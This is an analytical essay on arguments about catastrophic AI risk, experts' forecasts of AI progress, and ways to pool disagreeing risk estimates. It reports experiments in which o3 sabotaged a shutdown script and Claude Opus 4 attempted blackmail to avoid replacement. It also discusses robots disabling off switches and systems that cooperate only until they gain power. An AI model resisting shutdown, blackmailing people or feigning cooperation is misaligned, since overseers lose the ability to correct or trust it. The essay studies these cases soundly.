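Pinker thought the frightening scenarios were self-refuting. They usually involve a system that pursues a single goal by monstrous means, such as trying to cure cancer by giving people tumors to experiment on. He said that even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine, because its designers want several things at once. In his view, a system that pursued one goal regardless of everything else was unintelligent by definition.

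Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because any set of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and designers will always leave something out of that ranking. For example, nobody would think to list the color of the sky, but people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Pinker's appeal to the meaning of "intelligent" also conflicts with another of his arguments. When he denied that a superintelligent machine would want to dominate people, he distinguished being able to achieve a goal from having a particular goal. If the two are separate, a machine can be extremely good at achieving its goals without sharing our sense that giving people tumors is absurd. His stronger point was that competent engineers wouldn't build such a machine or put it in charge of anything without testing it first. That may be true, but it is a claim about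 engineers, so it belongs with the fourth premise.

Other skeptics answered the argument that AI would set its own goals. Wiener's argument was different, because his bottle factory ruins its owner by pursuing the goal he gave it. In 2014 Etzioni compared the fear that AI would start pursuing its own purposes to a fear that a calculator would start making its own calculations. JASON equated general AI with setting independent goals, and assured the Pentagon that existing weapons were not a step towards it.

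### Whether it would resist interference

The most popular reply to the third premise was that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, made this case in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and Pinker had been making it since 2014. They argued that people want power because their ancestors competed for food and mates, and that machines have no such ancestors.

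The argument that AI would have no drive to dominate is a good reply to science fiction films and to anyone who thinks machines will want revenge, but it doesn't answer Omohundro or Bostrom, who never relied on such a drive. Omohundro's chess robot protects itself only because it can't play chess when it is off.

Pinker did address that version, and called it fallacious. He pointed out that an iPhone doesn't resist when its owner drops it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to protect its colony. But Bostrom had claimed only that many intelligent agents would have a reason to preserve themselves. Pinker's examples refute the stronger claim that every complex system must do so. The iPhone isn't a counterexample to Bostrom's thesis because it doesn't plan, and the bee fits the thesis rather well, since it preserves itself only when this serves its colony.

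LeCun gave a better reply in a 2019 online exchange with Russell. Russell had described a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee, which gives it a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. LeCun answered that only an incompetent designer would leave safeguards out of the objective.

A small calculation shows where the two sides disagreed. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for delivering coffee, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch. A designer can fix this by subtracting 0.05 points for tampering, which lowers the expected score for disabling the switch to 0.95.

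LeCun was right that this fix is easy. But the robot could also lock the kitchen door or send its owner on an errand, and neither carries a penalty unless the designer has thought of it. Before 2023, nobody had shown whether designers could anticipate and penalize every such workaround in a system more inventive than they were.

### Whether people could correct it in time

In a 2017 essay, Brooks predicted that people would meet many annoying machines long before they met a malevolent superintelligence, and would adapt both the machines and the world along the way. This is probably the best skeptical reply, because it can be right even if the other premises are true. If progress is gradual, a catastrophe requires people to ignore or mishandle a long series of smaller failures.

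Russell largely agreed with this forecast. In the debate with Pinker, he said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed either by strict limits on further development or by a way to make the machines safe. But he thought this would happen only if people discussed the dangers in advance, as nuclear engineers discuss what happens when molten sodium meets water. He compared not discussing them to the behavior of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing was wrong.

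The warnings might also not be clear or early enough. Good's feedback loop could make progress sudden after a long gradual period. Bostrom pointed out that a system with bad goals might cooperate as long as cooperation served them, so years of good behavior would be weak evidence about what it would do once it had more power. Testing can also miss flaws. Russell's example was Intel's Pentium chip, which went on sale with an arithmetic bug despite extensive testing. Some people proposed switching a dangerous system off, but Russell objected in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that this assumes a superintelligent machine would not anticipate the attempt.

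In the 2014 essay that opens Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued for controlling dangerous equipment rather than the software directing it. He imagined cheap drones that fly around killing people, and said it hardly matters whether teenagers or an algorithm directs them, since the drones do the killing. This is sound advice about drones, but an AI system that could hire or deceive people could cause harm without any drones of its own.

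Lanier also compared the belief in superintelligence to a religion, with a day of reckoning and an all-powerful being, and Etzioni called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". These remarks are about the people who worry rather than their arguments. Some believers in superintelligence may well have religious motives, but that doesn't affect whether the four premises are true.

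Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of the argument on real systems. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, told OpenAI's o3 model to solve math problems and to allow a script to shut its computer down partway through. o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then made the instructions clearer by giving the shutdown priority over the problems, and o3 complied every time. Also in 2025, Anthropic placed 16 models in a fictional company, and in one version of the scenario its own Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs to avoid being replaced. The scenario left the models few other options.

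These results support a modest version of the second and third premises, since nobody had asked for sabotage or blackmail. The DeepMind result also gives LeCun some support, because a simple fix worked. None of the experiments involved a system that could outwit everyone overseeing it, so they don't test whether correction would come too late. Officials before 2023 couldn't have known about these results.

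### What researchers said when they read the argument

In its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts showed some researchers the argument Russell made on Edge and asked whether it pointed at an important problem. The 2016 figures are from Slate Star Codex, and the 2022 figures are from AI Impacts.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% |
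| Moderately important | 31% | 24% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| Work on it today is less valuable than work on other AI problems | 63% | 40% |
| Equally valuable | 28% | 33% |
| More valuable | 8% | 27% |

In 2022, 58% of these researchers called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. Yet 40% thought work on it was less valuable than work on other problems. The two opinions are compatible if the problem is real but too remote or vague to make progress on. In 2022, 57% also thought it was harder than other problems in AI. The blogger behind Slate Star Codex suspected another explanation, that people often accept an argument but carry on as before because acting on it would be a lot of work and make them look weird.

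We can't tell from the answers how many respondents expected a catastrophe. A researcher can agree that a badly chosen objective is an important problem while expecting engineers to solve it. Also, three of the five options were versions of "yes", which may have encouraged agreement. But even in 2016 only 11% said that the problem wasn't real. JASON would have been close to the truth if it had written that most researchers accepted the problem but didn't think it worth much work yet. It had no access to these results, but it could have asked researchers the same question.

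The surveys also included a version of Good's argument. Respondents read that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2022, 33% thought this argument likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance and 46% thought it unlikely. The 2016 figures were similar, at 29%, 22% and 49%. When AI Impacts asked how soon after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) there would be machines vastly better than people at every profession, the median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. Most researchers therefore doubted that superintelligence would arrive suddenly after HLMI, but many expected it to arrive eventually.

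AI Impacts also asked researchers in 2016 what people who worried about AI misunderstood, and 74 described a misunderstanding. The most common, given by 13, was that people underestimated how far away general AI was. Another 11 objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them. Of these two groups, only the second disputed the danger itself, and they may have been thinking of AI as films portray it.

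### Whether an official could set the argument aside on authority

Suppose an official can't find a mistake in the argument, then learns that most AI researchers aren't worried. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* that a genuine authority's belief should replace one's own reasons. Other philosophers, including Jennifer Lackey, think an expert's opinion is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest.

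Zagzebski's view works well when the authority is much more reliable than the person deferring. Suppose a doctor is right nine times in ten about whether a patient needs an operation, and the patient is right six times in ten. If the patient overrules the doctor whenever they disagree, she will be wrong much more often than if she defers. Suppose she weighs both opinions, starting from even odds and treating their errors as independent. The doctor's verdict gives odds of 9 to 1 that the doctor is right, and her own disagreement divides them by 1.5, leaving 6 to 1, so she still follows the doctor. But she now thinks the chance that the doctor is wrong is 14% rather than 10%, which could matter a great deal if a mistake would kill her.

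Lackey's main objection is that people who discard their own reasons can't tell when an authority is badly wrong. If a doctor prescribes a hundred times the normal dose, the patient needs what she knows about doses to notice the mistake.

Officials should still be humble about their ability to judge arguments. Someone who can't find the flaw in a design for a perpetual motion machine shouldn't invest in it, because laypeople are easy to fool and nearly all physicists agree that it won't work and can name the law it breaks. The skeptics of AI risk could not cite a comparable law. Ng thought the danger too distant, LeCun thought machines would have no wish to dominate, and Pinker doubted that the central concept made sense. Russell, whose credentials were as good as any AI researcher's, accepted the argument. AI researchers also hadn't shown that they could judge the consequences of superintelligence,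 and they would need to show this before their opinion could take the place of reasons.

She could have asked the skeptics which premise they rejected and how sure they were. If she gave the first premise an even chance, and each later one an even chance if the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. To get below one in a thousand, she would have to give each premise less than about an 18% chance, or be almost certain that one was false. The exact figure means little, because dividing the same argument into eight steps with even chances would give 0.4%. But dismissing the argument would still require a lot of confidence, more than any reply published by 2016 could justify.

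An official who read all this could reasonably have concluded, as Russell did, that catastrophe was unlikely. She could also have relied on AI researchers to tell her the state of their own technology, but relying on them was a reason to keep asking, since their answer could change quickly.

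## What the trend in AI capabilities showed at each date

Officials could check what AI researchers told them against public results, because researchers measure much of their progress with standard tests. From 2016 to 2022, computers became far better at recognizing images and then at handling language, but developers of self-driving cars and household robots repeatedly missed their target dates.

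### October 2016

The White House's best evidence of rapid progress came from a contest in which programs label photographs. The best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human error rate, which is 5% by one measure. The National Science and Technology Council attributed the improvement to more data, better learning methods and faster computers. But these programs didn't see as people do. The council described images that look like random noise to a person but that a trained program confidently labels as a particular object.

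AlphaGo's victory was harder to interpret. JASON wrote that people had long thought Go required something like general intelligence, but the same report found no sign of a revolution in general AI. The two statements can both be true because people had been wrong about Go: AlphaGo could play it and do nothing else. AlphaGo had also needed far more practice than a person. In their 2016 questionnaire, Grace and colleagues guessed that it had played a hundred million games against itself, while its opponent, Lee Sedol, had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

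If people decide after every AI victory at a game that the game never needed general intelligence, no victory can count as evidence that general AI is getting closer. The council avoided this problem by naming the tests in advance.

The council also pointed to sixty years of disappointed expectations. Besides Herbert Simon's prediction about chess, it mentioned early forecasts of automatic translation, a technology that had become usable only in the last few years. It cited a review by Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues of 95 predictions about the arrival of AI, made from 1950 to 2012. By the council's account, most of them had put general AI within the next 20 years. If people in 1960 and people in 2010 both expect general AI in 20 years, their forecasts are weak evidence of when it will arrive.

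JASON, the group most dismissive of general AI, was too optimistic about self-driving cars. In January 2017 it told the Pentagon that deep learning, the method behind the recent advances, had made these cars practical, and that they were now "limited less by technology than by policy". Six years later, driverless cars were carrying passengers in parts of only a few cities.

The White House had been more careful. It pointed out that American roads see about one death for every 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving car has to handle a huge number of rare situations correctly just to match human drivers. A car can do well in a demonstration and still be years from that standard. The same gap between a demonstration and a reliable product was a fair reason to discount impressive news about AI in general.

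### Whether past failures favor late dates

The record of failed AI predictions is biased, because general AI hadn't arrived by 2016 and only predictions that it would arrive sooner could have failed by then. Someone who had said in 1960 that it would take until 2200 might have been wrong by a century, and nobody would have known. The failed predictions would have been just as over-optimistic even if most forecasters had been far too pessimistic. They therefore don't show that people always predict AI too early, or that "decades away" is the safe answer.

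Predictions about narrower tasks are more informative because their outcomes are known, and the errors went in both directions. Chess took four times as long as Simon had expected, while image recognition improved faster than experts had predicted.

The finding that technology forecasts more than ten years out rarely beat a coin flip is a reason to widen the range around a predicted date, not to move the date later. Widening the range can matter just as much. Suppose an official believes that general AI will arrive between 30 and 50 years from now, with every year equally likely, so she sees no chance of it in the next 20 years. After learning how poor such forecasts are, she widens the range to between 5 and 75 years. The midpoint is still 40 years away, but the chance of general AI within 20 years has risen from zero to 15 in 70, or 21%.

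The covering letter to the White House report called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The poor record of such predictions counts against that confidence. The council's better argument was that decades of attempts to broaden narrow systems had made little progress. This was a good reason to expect a long wait, but only while narrow systems stayed narrow, and officials could monitor whether they did.

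### Mid-2020

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how much computing power had gone into training well-known AI systems. Since 2012, the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold in all. Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI thought that as long as this growth continued, it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than existing ones.

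That rate of growth couldn't continue for long, because the largest training run would use over eleven times more computing power each year. If one run cost $10 million and the price of computing halved every two years, the largest run three years later would cost more than $5 billion. Researchers who counted more systems later estimated that computing power doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2021, which is still almost a fourfold increase each year.

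Computing power is only an input, and a skeptic could fairly ask what all this money was buying. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a partial answer that January. They trained many language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. The models ranged from fewer than a thousand parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to 1.5 billion. For each one they measured the loss, a score for how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. When a model had enough data and training, its loss L depended on its number of parameters N:

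L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant, about 88 trillion. Each doubling of N divides the loss by 2^0.076, or about 1.05, so the loss falls by about 5%. The pattern held as models grew more than a million times larger, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that it was weakening for the largest models.

Skeptics could find some support in the matching formula for computing power, where the exponent is only 0.050. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times more computing. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that the trend must flatten eventually, since the loss can't fall below zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns against reading the trend as a universal theorem, because it is only an observed pattern and its slope differs between settings.

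But the formula also meant that a company could improve a model by spending more money, without a new idea, and could estimate beforehand how much better the model's predictions would be. JASON had told the Pentagon that general AI depended on breakthroughs, but by January 2020 there was evidence that at least some progress required only more spending.

The formula predicts a model's loss, not its abilities, so nobody could use it to tell what a larger model would be able to do. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. For that increase, the formula predicted a loss about 30% lower.

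The practical difference was much larger than one would expect from the 30% figure. Before GPT-3, getting the best results from a language model on a new task had usually meant retraining it on thousands of examples. GPT-3 could often manage a task without retraining, given an instruction and 10 to 100 examples. It could unscramble words, add three-digit numbers, and use a word correctly just after being given its definition. It correctly answered 71.2% of the questions on one trivia test, matching or beating models that researchers had retrained for that test and that, like GPT-3, couldn't look anything up.

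Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one statement follows from another. They also checked whether its training text contained the test questions, and marked or left out the few results that any overlap might have inflated.

A skeptic in mid-2020 could therefore have accurately called GPT-3 an impressive but unreliable text predictor. The council's statement that attempts to broaden narrow AI had made little headway would have been harder to defend, because GPT-3 was built for the narrow task of predicting text and had turned out to do dozens of others.

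AI researchers' forecasts for general AI didn't move earlier in these years. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. The year by which this group gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in the 2019 one. The change wasn't statistically significant in so small a group, and the new answers came before GPT-3 and weren't public until 2022. Still, the group had watched the field closely for those three years and didn't expect HLMI any sooner.

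They may not have been basing those dates on the progress they saw. Across the wider sample in the same study, researchers had brought forward their forecasts for 13 of 18 nearer-term milestones. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 25 years sooner than researchers had expected in 2016, and to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, 29 years sooner. Yet the date for HLMI stayed at about 2060, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's milestone dates and their HLMI date. Each person forecast only three milestones, so the study could have missed a weak connection. But if researchers can bring a milestone forward by 25 years without reconsidering HLMI, the stability of their HLMI date isn't very reassuring.

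### The end of 2022

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that specialists at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities had come merely from making the model and its training data bigger. Several expected larger models to be even better at learning new skills from a few examples.

That August, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest to find out how well people could predict this progress. He described it in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). Forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction platform, competed for prizes by predicting the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June in each of the next four years. One test, MATH, has problems from mathematics contests, and most people would get fewer than half of them right. Another, MMLU, has multiple-choice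 exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The best score on MATH when the contest began was 6.9%. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised this to 50.3%, and Google published the result on the day the forecasts were for. If Google had published a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. So the gap between the forecast and the result was partly luck. But the forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025, so they would have been about three years off in any case.

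Hypermind's forecasters may not have been very good, and its software limited how much uncertainty they could express, so Steinhardt looked at a separate forecast he had bought from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would pass 50% by 2026. Steinhardt thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. He had no recorded predictions to prove it, but when his group released MATH, someone told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

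Programs improved at mathematics much faster than forecasters expected, but they improved more slowly than expected on the fourth test, which measured how well they withstood deliberate attempts to fool them. People who worried about AI could find both results alarming. The slow progress on the fourth test was also a reason to expect delays before companies trusted AI with important work, as with self-driving cars.

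Other milestones were still arriving later than forecast or not at all. The probabilities given by researchers surveyed in 2016 implied that about four of the milestones tracked by Zhang and colleagues would be reached by January 2022. Two had been, in poker and Atari video games. Chance could explain the difference, but the result hardly suggests that AI was advancing faster than researchers expected in every area. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the progress in language obvious to the public, but an official who looked only at language would have overestimated the progress of AI as a whole.

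### The White House's own test

In 2016, researchers gave the council these signs of approaching general AI: success at broader, less structured tasks (such as all routine housecleaning), one method replacing several, and transfer learning. These signs are a fairer test than any chosen today, because nobody could have picked them to fit what happened next. As an example of transfer learning, the council imagined a program trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

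A small instance of transfer learning appeared within weeks. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), published that November, described single models trained on several pairs of languages at once. Such a model could then translate between two languages it had never seen paired. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first "true transfer learning" in machine translation. It was very close to the council's example, although the model had been trained on each language in other pairings and couldn't have written a poem in any of them.

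GPT-3 went much further, because it could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for. By mid-2020, transfer learning was clearly possible in language, though unreliable. A single type of network also did translation, question answering and other language tasks, for which researchers had once designed separate programs. JASON had expected deep learning to become one component of more complicated hybrid systems, but in language it had largely replaced the other methods.

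By the end of 2022, the same kind of network could do more than process language. In May, DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it did many of these things worse than specialized systems. Language models were also writing computer code, but nobody had a robot that could clean a house.

| Sign | By mid-2020 | By the end of 2022 |
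|---|---|---|
| Broader, less structured tasks | Partly, in text only | Mostly in text; no housecleaning robot |
| One method replacing several | Yes, in language | Yes, in language and images; early results in robotics |
| Transfer learning | Yes, in language, but unreliable | Yes, in language and code |

This scoring is open to argument. A strict judge would object that the council gave only one concrete example of broader tasks, which hadn't come close to happening. The researchers also didn't claim that general AI must follow soon after these signs, and some researchers may have been wrong about what to look for. But the council wanted milestones for early warning, and a warning only has to be good enough to justify another look. By mid-2020, two of the three signs had appeared in one large area of AI. An official who repeated the 2016 assessment after that without checking it was ignoring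 the council's own test. By the end of 2022, the evidence that the assessment needed checking was much stronger.

The council had already assigned its Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence to watch for milestones. The subcommittee was set up in May 2016 and had members from some twenty agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. The council also wanted it to report regularly to senior officials, revise the list of milestones as expert opinion changed, and consider informing the public. The government was also to watch for milestones in other countries, and companies were to tell it when they expected to reach one soon. These recommendations were sensible, but they didn't bind the next administration, and the officials who made them left office three months later.

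Much of the information such a report needed was public. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford University, compared GPT-3 with GPT-2 and noted that GPT-2 mostly could not learn tasks from a few examples. In 2020, at least, OpenAI was publishing the scaling laws, the size of its largest model and a list of that model's failures, although the council had worried that competition might make companies more secretive about their progress.

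### How the forecasts turned out

Later events can't make an earlier belief more or less reasonable, but they help show how well AI researchers predicted progress in their own field. The best check is the 2016 survey, which asked about 32 specific tasks. In an analysis for AI Impacts, Levermore (2023) judged which of them AI had managed by February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine successes, and he counted ten. AI had improved faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

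A forecaster can get the total right and still be wrong about which tasks will succeed. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and giving every task a 50% chance scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks but gave each a 28% chance, which also adds up to nine successes, would have scored 0.22.

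The researchers were probably a little better than that comparison suggests, because Levermore rounded their probabilities in a way that counted against them. His verdicts are also debatable, such as his decision that AI couldn't yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. He found that researchers were about right on the overall pace of progress over six years but unreliable on particular tasks.

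People underestimated how well AI would do on tests of reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the organizers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have since checked the forecasts on 38 of its 172 questions. This table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
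|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, another language model test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Specialists did better than superforecasters here, which supports asking AI researchers about AI. Both groups expected much faster progress than occurred in making hydrogen cheaply and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favors such a formula. Even so, the result suggests that extending current trends would have been a reasonable approach for an official.

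Experts' forecasts also seem to be more accurate when they are made formally. A year after his first contest, Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the experts who had made formal predictions about MATH and MMLU were now doing fairly well, and that his own forecasts had been close on both tests. The experts he had thought so wrong in 2022 had only given their views in casual conversation. If he is right, officials who want useful forecasts from researchers should ask for probabilities and record the answers. The White House and JASON did not do this with the experts who came to their workshops and briefings.

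Two of the forecasts in the 2016 survey were wrong in opposite directions. The median respondent expected AI to fold laundry as well as a clothing-store employee in under six years, but Levermore found that it still couldn't in 2023. Researchers expected AI to take 43 years, until about 2059, to routinely prove theorems worth publishing in the top mathematics journals. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) still predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The writer decided with five months left in the year that this prediction had proved wrong, though the case was less clear-cut on a closer look. By December, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, so the 2016 forecast for mathematics was wrong by more than thirty years.

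In May 2026, on the research group Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, Greg Burnham argued that a new reasoning test can no longer combine all the features of the classic ones, which were text-only, quick to do, easy to grade and something that human experts did better than AI. Every test in Steinhardt's contest would have seemed hard for AI in 2016, but it is now difficult to invent a test that is as hard for current AI.

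It is not yet quite clear whether the White House was wrong about general AI. Its letter gave a period of 20 years, which ends in October 2036, and AI systems in late 2026 still fall short of people at some kinds of mental work. If general AI arrives in 2035, "at least decades" will have been wrong by a year or so, but "very unlikely" could still have been a fair description, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, found that its wrong predictions were wrong more about timing than about direction. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model. It marked that prediction wrong a year later, shortly before it came true.

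The forecasts fit the wide range of dates much better than they fit confidence that general AI was "decades away". Researchers could be roughly right about the average pace of progress and still be wrong by decades about a particular ability. General AI is a single event, so errors in predicting it can't average out. Accuracy in forecasting test scores is also not a guide to whose view of the danger to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk, the correlations were all close to zero.

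## How to decide when experts' risk estimates disagree

At the end of 2022, an official who asked AI researchers how dangerous advanced AI would be could get almost any answer. In AI Impacts' survey that year, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share who put it at 50% or more was 9%, up from 3% in 2016. None of the researchers had a track record that showed which of them to believe, but the official still had to decide whether to act. She could combine their answers into one probability and act on that, or look for a decision rule that doesn't need one.

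### Pooling

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. The common methods give very different results for the 2022 survey.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Each person votes on whether the event will happen | No catastrophe, by about ten to one |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | Add up the *n* answers and divide by *n* | 14% |
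| Geometric mean | Multiply the *n* answers and take the *n*th root | 0% |

A majority vote among experts is a poor way to judge a risk. If every researcher gave extinction a 40% chance, they would all vote that it won't happen. The result also depends on the threshold they vote on. At least half of the respondents to the 2022 survey would have agreed that the risk was 5% or more, but 52% would have denied that it was 10% or more.

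Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, describe a stranger problem, the discursive dilemma. Suppose three researchers vote on an argument about AI:

| | General AI will arrive by 2100 | If it does, it will be hard to control | General AI that is hard to control will arrive by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
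| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each researcher is consistent, but most accept the first premise, most accept the second, and most reject the conclusion that follows from them. An official could truthfully report either that each step of the argument has majority support or that most experts reject its conclusion.

The median protects against joke and careless answers, because an extreme answer can become more extreme without moving it. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how worried the more worried respondents are. If everyone who answered above 5% in the 2022 survey had answered 100% instead, the median would still have been 5%.

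The arithmetic mean counts every answer in full. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only an arithmetic mean, weighted or unweighted, meets two conditions: the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group agrees with its members when they agree on everything. Dietrich and List think this supports the mean's fairness rather than its accuracy. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, thinks accuracy favors it too, because if the group adopts anything other than an arithmetic mean, there is always some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate.

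The mean has a flaw in that the result depends on whether you average the experts' estimates before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose one expert puts a danger at 1% and another at 50%, and then both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real. Their estimates rise to 9% and 91%, which average 50%. But averaging their original estimates gives 25.5%, and updating that figure on the same evidence gives 77%.

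The geometric mean avoids this. The full method takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The two experts end up at 50% whether they pool before or after seeing the evidence. The method also gives more weight to low probabilities. If two people are looking for lost keys and one has already searched the kitchen, his tiny probability for the kitchen reflects that search, and taking the arithmetic mean of his estimate and the other person's 30% loses most of that information. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, suggests that this is why geometric pooling has typically predicted better than the arithmetic mean on real data.

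But a single zero makes the whole product zero, and about 140 people in the 2022 survey answered zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and treats it as an advantage, because it lets any member of a group block an outcome they detest. That may suit a committee whose members must all consent, but a researcher who answers zero in a survey probably doesn't mean to overrule everyone else, and may only be rounding down. Dietrich and List define geometric pooling only for people who rule nothing out. In a larger survey described in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the answers of 1,321 researchers ranged from 0% to 100%. The pooled probability doesn't exist in that case, because the answers of 0% make the product for extinction zero and the answers of 100% make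 the product for survival zero too.

An analyst could replace the zeros with small numbers, but nobody asked the respondents which small numbers they meant, and the result depends heavily on her choice. If a quarter of the respondents answered zero, replacing their answers with one in a million instead of one in a thousand lowers the geometric mean by a factor of more than five.

All of these averages fall between the lowest and highest answers, but the right answer can lie outside that range. Suppose two researchers each put a risk at 10% after studying separate evidence. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence against the danger, and their combined evidence should lower the estimate to about 1%. If both started at 1%, each has found evidence for it, and the combined estimate should be 55%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying rather than averaging in such cases. That advice doesn't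 seem to apply to AI researchers in 2022, though, because nobody had private observations of a superintelligence. Most of them had either read the same few arguments or not read them at all.

An official who asked AI systems today would face the same problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers. The median was 10%, and nine in ten models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human experts gave. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had studied the question separately.

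### Equal weight and total evidence

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which two people disagree after looking at the same evidence. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes between treating an advisor as a guru and as a peer. A person should believe whatever a guru would believe if the guru also had his evidence. He should give the conclusion of a peer, someone he considers equally good at judging the question, the same weight as his own. Otherwise he could decide that he was the better judge merely by counting their disagreements and assuming that the peer had usually been wrong.

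Officials have to assess an advisor before they learn what the advisor concluded. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes a principle that a person's belief should depend on how likely he thought the claim was before he worked through it and found out what his advisor thought. An official therefore can't treat Russell as less of an authority because Russell turned out to be worried, or LeCun because LeCun turned out not to be.

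Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, objects to giving peers' opinions equal weight. Suppose two jurors who are peers hear the same trial, and one thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty while the other thinks 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, even if the evidence clearly supports 20% and the first juror misread it. Kelly defends the Total Evidence View, on which people should consider all the evidence they have. For the jurors, that includes the evidence from the trial and the fact that a sensible person disagrees about it.

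The two views require different work from an official, who isn't the experts' peer. Elga thinks his view extends to advisors who are better or worse judges than oneself, so she could simply weight the researchers' estimates by their reliability. On Kelly's view, she also has to read the arguments. Kelly's view seems right when a quarter of the experts have answered zero, because no argument skeptics had published came close to supporting zero. She should take the skeptics' doubts into account, but the arguments give her no reason to let those doubts override everyone else's estimates.

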